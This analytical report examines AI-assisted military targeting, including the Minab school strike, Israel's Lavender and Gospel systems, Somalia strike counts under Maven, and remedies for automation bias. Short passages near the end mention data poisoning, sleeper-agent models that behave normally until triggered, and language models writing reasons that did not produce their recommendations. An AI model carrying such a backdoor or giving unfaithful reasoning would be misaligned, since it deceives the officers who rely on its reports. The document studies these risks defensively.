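
The failure to maintain data is the best-supported of these explanations, with evidence from satellite images and several groups of anonymous sources. All the explanations depend on the wrong record, which existed before the staff cuts and long before the hurry of February 2026. Reviewers had also looked at the building several times when there was no war to prepare for, and had not corrected the entry. Lack of time, missing staff and trust in Maven may each explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end. Of these, the claim about Maven has the least public support, since it comes from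 one news organisation's unnamed sources.

### The unreleased report and the UN's conclusion

The US military soon had strong evidence that it was responsible. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours, and Cohen writes that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. In March, The Intercept (2026), citing two US officials, reported that the preliminary inquiry had found a "targeting error". President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault and that he did not think the United States was to blame.

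Admiral Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the inquiry, and the general's team submitted its report in April. The report then stayed under review at Centcom. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but one of Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time. Sources also said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews with those involved and let only a handful of officers see them. If so, the command withheld the most useful lessons from officers still planning strikes on Iran.

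In October, Bloomberg also reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said publicly that the inquiry was continuing.

Without waiting for the Pentagon, a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a second strike on the same day, which killed 21 or 22 people at and around a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) notes that Centcom attributed the Lamerd strike to an Iranian cruise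 missile, although video and physical evidence pointed to a new American missile. The UN report is not binding, but it could support later court cases.

The White House has responded to questions about Minab by saying that the United States "does not target civilians". This denies deliberate killing, but an attack can be indiscriminate even if nobody wanted to hit a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) made a similar point in March, arguing that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not done so. On that view, the website, the painted playground and the analyst's remark matter because they show how little effort it would have taken to identify the school correctly.

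### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Bloomberg reported that staff expected a warning about old intelligence and did not get one, but CNN reported that the warnings existed and commanders set them aside. Both accounts could be right if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but not on other people's Maven screens, or if only some users could see them. The Pentagon could settle much of this by disclosing whether the school's own record carried an alert and, if so, who saw it.

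If an approving commander saw the alert, that commander decided to go ahead anyway, and overreliance on software would explain little. If the alert existed but Maven did not display it, the fault would lie in how the two systems were connected. If the record had no alert, Bloomberg's claim matters more, because reviewers could have relied only on their own initiative.

Usage logs could show whether anyone opened a recent image of the site in the last days before the strike, and for how long. Interviews and training materials could show why others did not. They may have trusted Maven to alert them to a problem, or had too many targets left to get through. The inquiry's interviewers have presumably asked about this, but an officer questioned after the deaths of 120 children may prefer to give either reason rather than admit to not having thought of checking, so the interviews would need to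 be compared with the logs.

Analysts could also compare the records for all of the first day's more than 1,000 targets with images from February 2026 and count the mistakes. If mistakes were as common among targets that staff had reviewed without time pressure as among those they approved in the last few days, a lack of time would explain little. To test reliance on Maven, researchers could give some officers an outdated record in Maven and others the same record in an ordinary file, then compare how often each group asks for a new image.

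Some of this evidence may not exist. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, asked about a man who died after US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson replied that they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If Centcom kept no better records in 2026, even the full report on Minab may not show how much the people who approved the target relied on Maven.

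## Gaza, Somalia and Syria: testimony and strike records

Outsiders who cannot wait for an official inquiry can study a system like Maven by interviewing people who used it or by comparing strikes and deaths before and after the software arrived. Most of the public evidence on Israel's targeting software comes from interviews, while the main study of US strikes in Somalia relies on counts of strikes and deaths.

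### What officers said about Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously. All had served during the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that produced targets.

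According to the officers, the military trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for people with similar features, such as changing phones every few months, and gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold became possible targets, about 37,000 at the peak. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a man marked as a target entered his family home, where aircraft often attacked him.

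One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male teacher. The officers also said that about one in ten people marked was not a militant. The military had checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent correct. About two weeks into the war, it allowed officers to use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

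The 90 percent figure is more informative than Maven's 60 percent because it clearly measures the share of marked people who were militants. But it holds only for the threshold and the definition of "militant" that the military used when it drew the sample. The officers said that the military sometimes widened the definition, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold would also add people with weaker evidence against them. If one in ten of the 37,000 names on the list was wrong, 3,700 of the people listed were not militants, although the military did not attack everyone on the list.

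The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute may be partly about words, since a program that combines sources and ranks the results could be called either a database or a prediction system. The military's statement about analysts also describes its rules rather than the practice the officers reported.

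The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military turned to Gospel after using up the targets it had compiled before the war. Officers disagreed about the quality of the AI's intelligence and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. According to the Post, an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. A Lavender prediction once had to be supported by two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but one was enough after the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any such confirmation.

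In a footnote citing the Post's account, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They did not investigate the matter themselves and describe the wider controversy as beyond their paper's scope.

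Their explanation is compatible with very short reviews, because a commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate has already decided that the list is good enough and may see no need for officers to spend longer on each name. The weaker confirmation rule in the Post's account also fits +972's reporting better than it fits the footnote. The larger uncertainty is how common 20-second reviews were. They may have been normal for junior suspects in the first weeks of the war but rare for senior commanders and for buildings that analysts had studied for days.

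The testimony of six people cannot settle this. Each of them knew mainly their own unit, and officers troubled by what they did may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The 20-second figure is an estimate from memory, and the true average could easily have been a minute, though even that would leave little time to read an intelligence file. The officers had little to gain from describing their own carelessness, while the military, which could check its computer logs, has an obvious interest in denying it.

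*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews what was known about such systems, including Lavender and Gospel, by September 2024. It treats reports about them as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description, because without privileged access it is difficult to identify what a system contributed to a particular use of force.

### Software errors, shallow reviews and permissive rules

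A strike that kills civilians may result from a software error, a careless review, or a rule that allowed the deaths. Reports from 2025 include cases in which these causes can be distinguished, although people debating Lavender often treat them as one problem.

In February 2025, the Associated Press described an AI system's error that an Israeli intelligence officer said he had caught in review. The system had treated a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles, titled "finals" in Arabic, as incriminating. The spreadsheet listed at least 1,000 students taking exams.

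The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israel had used an AI tool that analyses phone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An air strike killed him in October 2023, and Airwars found that it also killed more than 125 civilians. The tool seems to have helped find the right man, so a closer check of his identity would not have saved the civilians, who died because commanders decided to attack him there.

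Officers who spoke to +972 said that early in the war the military was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The military replied that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much such limits can matter. Suppose software marks 100 men, ten of them by mistake, and reviewers stop one of the ten wrong strikes. The other 99 strikes kill an average of three bystanders each, so 297 bystanders and nine wrongly identified men die, or 306 civilians in total. A perfect review would also cancel the other nine wrong strikes, saving 36 people. If commanders instead waited until each man was alone, they would save all 297 bystanders, even if the reviews didn't improve.

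The three problems affect one another. Commanders who lower Lavender's threshold get more targets, more errors among them and less time to review each one. Waiting until a man is alone may mean losing track of him, and a commander who expects him to attack soon may not accept that risk.

Total deaths do little to separate the causes. In August 2025, +972 and The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. If the figures are right, named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. But wrong identifications, careless reviews and permissive rules would all lower that share, and so would strikes that didn't involve AI.

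### Somalia before and after December 2017

Counts of strikes and deaths are more useful when software arrives on a known date and little else changes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, compares counts from Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Katrina Manson, Maven's image-recognition software reached US special forces at Baledogle Airbase. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the counts, and the rate in the third row is calculated from them.

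| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians reported killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

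About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with 31 of the 153 later ones (just over one in five). Chance could explain much of this increase. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would appear about 28 percent of the time.

The increase in the number of strikes is too large to be chance. Shabibi considers it consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. But in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). This lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations forces in Africa at the time (The Intercept, 2020), said the burden of proof for who could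 be targeted, and why, "changed dramatically". The White House refused to explicitly confirm or deny the change.

The timing of the increase fits the rule change better than it fits Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. It counted 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year. Both periods averaged almost four strikes a month. The pace rose again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Comparing two-year periods hides this sequence because the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones.

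December 2017 is also only the date of Maven's delivery. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, and Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that early errors, such as mistaking a cloud for a bus, infuriated the operators. Maven therefore probably had no influence on strikes for part of the "after" period. Any effect is more likely in 2019, when the software had improved and the number of strikes was rising again, but the published totals do not separate the two years.

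Bot Mutiny also cites Manson's figures showing that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and at times less than 10 percent. Shabibi does not apply these figures to Somalia, which was not new terrain for the software because developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

Other changes could have raised the number of deaths per strike. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, published by The Continent, quotes an anonymous drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia in 2018. He said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". In Afghanistan, a strike normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, and he said the military relaxed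 these in Africa. This is only one person's account, but relaxing the conditions could have led to more civilian deaths even without AI.

The counts cannot separate Maven's effect from the effect of these changes. Suppose the looser rules raised civilian deaths per strike by 10 percent and Maven raised them by another 20 percent. The rate would go from 39 to about 52 per 100 strikes. It would rise by the same amount if the rules had raised deaths per strike by 65 percent and Maven had cut them by 20 percent.

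### How reliable the counts are

Airwars records alleged strikes, including some that the United States has never acknowledged. Hiiraan Online explains that such broad criteria help to hold a government to account if it has passed off its own covert strikes as someone else's, but also risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States.

Civilian death counts also depend on the standard of evidence. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that the US military has confirmed or at least two credible sources have reported. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison, which cover four years of the campaign, add up to 104. That is higher than the archived page's minimum for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably used revised data or a looser standard. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 63 US air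 and drone strikes in 2019 and 0 to 29 civilian deaths. According to Airwars, the US military's own total for its campaign in Somalia is five civilian deaths.

The comparison could still be sound if these uncertainties were the same in both periods. But journalists and human rights groups may have looked harder at Somalia after the number of strikes rose, and so found a larger share of the deaths. They might also have found a smaller share, since reporters may never learn of deaths in remote areas controlled by al-Shabaab, the main armed group.

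Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion but do not show that Maven increased harm, and the article's headline makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for people who claim a benefit. A Palantir spokesperson, replying to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company could support this by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, if the military allowed it. The Somali figures are weak evidence either way about Palantir's product, because the company had not yet built its platform when the first algorithms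 reached Baledogle.

Manson did give Texas Public Radio one example of a possible benefit. US forces were about to target a farmer walking across a field, but they called off the strike in time. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, whereas the AI had spotted him very quickly. This shows that software can detect a civilian sooner than a tired or distracted analyst. However, it is unclear whether the AI's detection helped stop the strike or the operators stopped it on their own and compared the times later.

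Airwars could improve the comparison by dividing its existing records into three periods: before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and after Maven's arrival. If deaths per strike rose in the second period and then stayed level, the new rules would be a more likely cause than Maven. A stronger test would need a list of the strikes in which Maven was used, but Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, notes that even the number of such strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified. A US official said that Maven had helped to identify targets for the February 2024 strikes in those countries, but Airwars found that a general admission of this kind was not enough.

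### The van at Barisha

One strike, on the night of 26 October 2019, has a public account of what Maven detected and what people did next. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

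The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2019). Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that the cousins were driving him home after the three finished work at an olive press. Photographs of the shrapnel and the damaged van supported his account of the helicopter attack.

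As far as anyone knows, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. No published account suggests that the software labelled the van hostile. People inferred the threat from where the van was going and how it moved.

Michigan Public (2023) summarises the timeline in the Pentagon's internal review. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned onto a road towards the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before US forces tried to warn it off. At 11:27, when the van was about 179 metres from the soldiers, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road. Barakat said that he and his friends saw no such warning. At 40 kilometres an hour, a van covers 179 metres in 16 seconds.

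According to Michigan Public (2020), a military spokesman later explained why US forces had treated the men as enemies. He said the van accelerated after the warning shots, when an innocent driver would normally have stopped and turned around. After the helicopter hit the van, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands, and US forces took this as hostile intent and fired again. The military classified the men as enemy combatants, although they had not opened fire and it found no evidence that they had weapons.

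This evidence has the same weakness as some of the reasons the captain of the Vincennes gave for firing. A frightened driver who did not understand the shots might also have sped up, and men escaping from a burning van at night might run in any direction. Such behaviour can justify caution without making it much more likely that the men were fighters.

*Pentagon files reveal flaws in US claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid*, on the WFDD website, identifies flaws in two stronger claims about the van. A US pilot had reported secondary explosions from the van, which suggested it carried weapons, but the review could not determine what had exploded, and there is no sign that investigators visited the site. A defence official had cited initial reports that the van fired on the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it.

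The military nevertheless rejected Barakat's claim. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* describes a 14-page assessment in which the military considered evidence from NPR and Airwars and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. After NPR's investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Dana Pittard, a retired major general who had helped lead the fight against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an approaching van. He may be right, since a van can carry a large bomb and the soldiers had seconds to decide. But soldiers can act reasonably and still kill civilians, so the military could have acknowledged that the dead men were civilians without condemning the soldiers.

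Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates Maven's known role. Without the detection, the van might have passed unnoticed and all three men might have lived. It might also have come much closer before anyone saw it, leaving even less time for a warning. Early detection gives people more time, but this helps a vehicle's occupants only if someone uses the time to find out who they are.

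The evidence that Maven was involved comes from one book. Shabibi relies on that book, and later entries such as Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* rely on Shabibi, so they add no independent confirmation. According to NPR's summary of the Pentagon's timeline, troops saw the van at 11:26. If the military kept the video and a log of Maven's detections, it could establish whether the software's alert came before or after that sighting, and whether the commander received the alert as "vehicle" or with a description that someone had added.

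## Training, interface design and rules meant to improve human review

Governments name automation bias as a danger in their statements on military AI. Kahn and colleagues write that governments are still working out which techniques and policies reduce it most effectively, and that behavioural research on the problem in armed forces is limited. Much of the evidence for particular remedies therefore comes from civilians, and some remedies rest mainly on reasoning about how errors arise.

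### Practice with wrong advice

Lyell and Coiera found that consistently accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors than erratic ones. This suggests exposing officers to an aid's mistakes in an exercise. An instructor would give them a long run of correct target nominations, then a wrong one, and afterwards show them what they had approved.

The finding makes this remedy plausible but does not test it. The study compared people while they were working with steady or erratic aids, so it does not show how long a lesson from an exercise would last. If officers grow careless again after a month of correct advice, they will need to repeat the exercise every few weeks. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but that comparison could not isolate the effect of their training.

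A course can also make people reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations, 100 of them wrong. Before the course, its reviewers reject 60 of the wrong nominations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Afterwards they reject 80 of the wrong ones and 135 of the right ones, so they catch 20 more errors but also reject 90 more valid targets.

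Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. Its measure of discrimination, d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject and F is the share of correct ones that they reject. The z function converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Before: z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.898

After: z(0.80) − z(0.15) = 0.842 + 1.036 = 1.878

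Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) has hardly changed, because they have only become more suspicious of everything. A course that taught them to recognise a crane, or to ask when someone last confirmed a record, should raise d′.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to train commanders and technical staff as well as operators, and to teach all of them how these systems fail. They warn of deskilling, in which people who repeatedly defer to software lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. Officers would also have to work through some cases without software, because practice with faulty software would not prevent deskilling.

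### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

All participants in the aircraft-identification experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so the results cannot show whether answering first helped. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some officers to answer first and others to see the software's label from the start.

If officers judge each unmarked image before seeing the software's label, one who has decided that an object is a crane will probably notice when the software labels it a launcher. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice, and looking at every image unmarked would give up much of the time the software saves.

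A headquarters could limit the extra work by using a random sample. If analysts first saw one nomination in 20 as an unmarked image and spent two minutes on each, 1,000 nominations would require 100 minutes of work. The headquarters could also use the sample to track how often analysts and the software disagree. A sudden rise in disagreement after a move to new terrain would be an early sign of distribution shift, even before anyone knew whether the analysts or the software were right. The method works for images, but it would not catch an error in a stored record unless the analyst also had a source outside the database.

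### Dates, sources and confidence on the display

In the experiment on the military task of reassigning surveillance aircraft, imperfect advice did less harm when operators could see the relevant features of the mission. This reasonably supports showing people the basis of a recommendation. But the age of a record is a different kind of information, and it helps only if someone acts on it.

Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly approved some targets despite warnings that the targets' records needed another check. If 600 of 1,000 targets carry the same warning about old data, the warning does little to help an officer decide which to check first, and spending ten minutes on each would take 100 hours. Designers could reserve a stronger warning for old records of buildings near homes, or block approval until someone attaches a recent image. Commanders would want to be able to override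 the block in an emergency. If the system logged every override, their superiors could see whether commanders were using it routinely.

A confidence score is helpful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the nominations marked "80 percent" are right. The Air Force program that was 90 percent confident and right about a quarter of the time was badly miscalibrated, and displaying its score could have made matters worse. Testers can check calibration by grouping past nominations by score. If 150 out of 200 nominations marked "80 percent" were right, the observed rate is 75 percent with a margin of error of about six points, so the label may well be accurate. But this result applies only to the region and season that the 200 nominations came from, and testers need to know whether each one was right.

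Separating the sources does not necessarily help either. In the experiment with used cars, it led people to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. An armed force should therefore test such a display on trained analysts, with errors deliberately inserted, before assuming that more detail improves review.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

An explanation is evidence for a nomination only if right nominations come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. A language model may be able to write an equally fluent case for either. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a launcher flag that was 15 percent likely to be right is no more likely to be right after the officer reads the explanation. An officer who treats the explanation as three times as likely to accompany a correct flag as a wrong one will raise the estimate from 15 to about 35 percent, making it less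 accurate.

A link to the original image or record is a better safeguard, as the earlier experiment with source citations suggested, but it does not help an officer who never opens it. Logging what people open is therefore as important as providing the links.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to preserve "chain-of-thought reasoning traces", the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. They add that acquisition standards could require these traces to be faithful. This is necessary because a model can write reasons that did not produce its recommendation. The traces would help investigators, who have time to compare them with other logs. On an approver's screen, they could be one more long and persuasive explanation. An approver with 72 seconds would probably gain more from the date of the record and a recent image.

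### A second reviewer or a second machine

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 wrong nominations. If their misses are independent, nine wrong nominations get past both. But if 20 of the 30 can't be detected from the display because the error is in a stored record, both reviewers will miss those 20. Each also misses ten of the other 80, and if those misses are independent, about one gets past both. The pair then lets through about 21 wrong nominations, more than twice as many as if all their misses were independent.

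A second reviewer also increases the number of valid targets rejected by mistake. If either person can stop a strike, and each independently rejects 5 percent of valid targets, the pair will reject almost 10 percent. Giving every nomination two reviews also cuts the time twenty people have for each review from 72 seconds to 36. A second reviewer makes most sense if they have a source that the first did not use and give an opinion before learning the first person's decision.

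Using a second machine to check the first could save time, but the second can make the same errors. Suppose 60 of 100 errors come from misread images and 40 from outdated records. A checking program that examines the images again and catches 90 percent of the misreadings stops 54 errors and leaves 46. Even a perfect image checker would leave the 40 errors from outdated records, however many copies were used. A vendor who tested the program only on misread images could truthfully advertise a 90 percent catch rate, although the program caught only 54 percent of all the errors.

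Two programs may also make the same error even if they use different databases. If developers trained both on images with no cranes, both may mistake a crane for a launcher. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that an adversary could exploit this by feeding a system false sensor data during an operation or by corrupting the examples a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Either attack could affect every checker that relies on the same sensors or training data. The tools that Palantir built after Minab have the same weakness if they consult only the official target database.

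### How to measure review

The share of nominations that reviewers reject, often called the override rate, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a low rate could come from an excellent system or from reviewers who approve almost everything. Two units may each receive 1,000 nominations and correctly reject 20, an override rate of 2 percent. In one unit, those 20 were the only wrong nominations, so reviewers made no mistakes. In the other, the software made 200 wrong nominations, and reviewers approved 180 of them.

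A headquarters needs to know what share of wrong advice its reviewers accept and what share of correct advice they reject. Time spent and sources opened can help explain those two rates. An officer who approved a nomination in four seconds without opening the image did not examine the evidence, but one who spent three minutes may have studied it or may have been interrupted. If a commander required at least a minute for each nomination, some officers would simply wait for the minute to pass.

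Reviewers' error rates have to come mainly from exercises with inserted errors, because people in war often learn the truth late or never. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage. A military trainer could take sound target nominations, introduce one error into each, and mix them with unaltered ones. The errors should include wrong labels, outdated records and single images that appear as two sources. In live operations, the system would also need a reliable way to remove every inserted nomination before it could reach a firing unit.

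Suppose the trainer inserts 60 errors and reviewers catch them all. This is a good result, but the true miss rate, p, need not be zero. The chance of catching all 60 is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Reviewers who miss about 5 percent of errors would still get a perfect score in one exercise in 20. If 100 wrong nominations reached them during a campaign, they would approve about five. To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 1 percent, the trainer would have to insert 299 errors and the reviewers would have to catch them all. When reviewers miss none, dividing three by the number of inserted errors gives approximately the upper limit.

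The calculation assumes that all the errors are about equally hard to catch. If only ten of the 60 were outdated records, a perfect score on those ten would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 percent for that type. An overall pass could therefore hide a serious weakness in the kind of review that failed at Minab. The trainer should report each type of error separately and insert more of the types that would do the most harm.

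Inserted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors there are. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 inserted errors, or 75 percent, and find 30 real errors in the same set of nominations. If real errors are as easy to catch as inserted ones, the set contained about 40, and reviewers missed about ten. Real errors may well be harder to catch, since a trainer can only insert kinds of error someone has thought of.

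People may also be more careful during an exercise. If 20 of 1,000 real nominations are wrong and a trainer adds 60 false ones, the share of errors rises from 2 percent to 7.5 percent. Reviewers who meet errors more often will probably look harder, and their scores will then overstate their everyday performance. A unit that inserts errors permanently benefits from this effect, because the added errors help keep reviewers alert. Testing reviewers would not expose what Rosen and Anderson-Samways call a sleeper agent, a model that someone has altered to behave normally until a condition triggers it.

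The official figures for Maven mentioned so far cover users, speed and numbers of targets, and none is a measure of this kind. An armed force might reasonably keep its miss rates secret, because an enemy could use them to design better decoys. It could still give them to lawmakers in confidence, or publish how many errors it inserted and whether reviewers met a fixed standard.

### What the Pentagon's rules cover

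The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it leaves out software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action, even though such software shapes decisions to kill.

Kahn describes American policy more broadly, as aiming at "appropriate levels of human judgment" in every kind of military system that might use AI. These views are compatible, because a principle can apply to Maven even if the directive's detailed requirements do not. But a principle does not specify how an officer should review a nomination, or require a headquarters to count the errors it missed.

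Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and careful human review of each target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Making a named person accountable would take little work, but the reviews could take a great deal of time. Reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages, for ten minutes each time, would take 500 hours. Reviewers might also repeat the same mistake at all three stages, unless the rule required new information at one of them.

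Officials accept that the directive is out of date, though perhaps for other reasons. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned lessons from Iran, but his examples were interceptors in space and systems that hunt for naval mines. A revision based on these examples could still fail to cover officers who approve targets on a Maven screen.

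The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, issued in a 2021 memo, that encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on them on 14 October 2026 after surveying officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without that monitoring, nobody can notice a fall in the rate at which reviewers catch errors. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out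 that the principles are in a memo, not a departmental instruction.

### Fewer people to do the checking

The office that promotes these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. A council meant to share experience across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the staff shortage could make it harder to teach service members when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

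The cuts to civilian-protection staff described earlier were larger. Those teams could have given the second reviewer different information, since their job was to look for civilians rather than targets. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* links the cuts to Defense Secretary Hegseth's emphasis on "maximum lethality" and his contempt for what he called "stupid rules of engagement". The outlet leans towards advocacy, but numbers reported elsewhere support its claim that he oversaw the dismantling of this work.

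These concerns reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the House's bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

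The list includes nobody from the Pentagon, Palantir or a targeting staff, so the testimony is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how long officers spend on a nomination. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

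### Unfinished defence bills

Congress could turn some of these proposals into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The 2026 act already created a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 bill meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such a provision would protect the right to decide but do less to improve the decisions, because an officer can have that authority and still approve everything without reading it.

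The House version of the defence bill would set up a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, including those that arise in operations. This could be valuable if it covered near misses, such as wrong nominations that a reviewer caught, as well as failures that ended in deaths. Its coverage would depend heavily on how an incident is defined. If Maven displayed an outdated record exactly as its designers intended, officials might log the result as an intelligence failure and leave it out. The bill would also speed up the approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Soldiers would get better software sooner, but reviewers would have to learn a new model's weak points more often.

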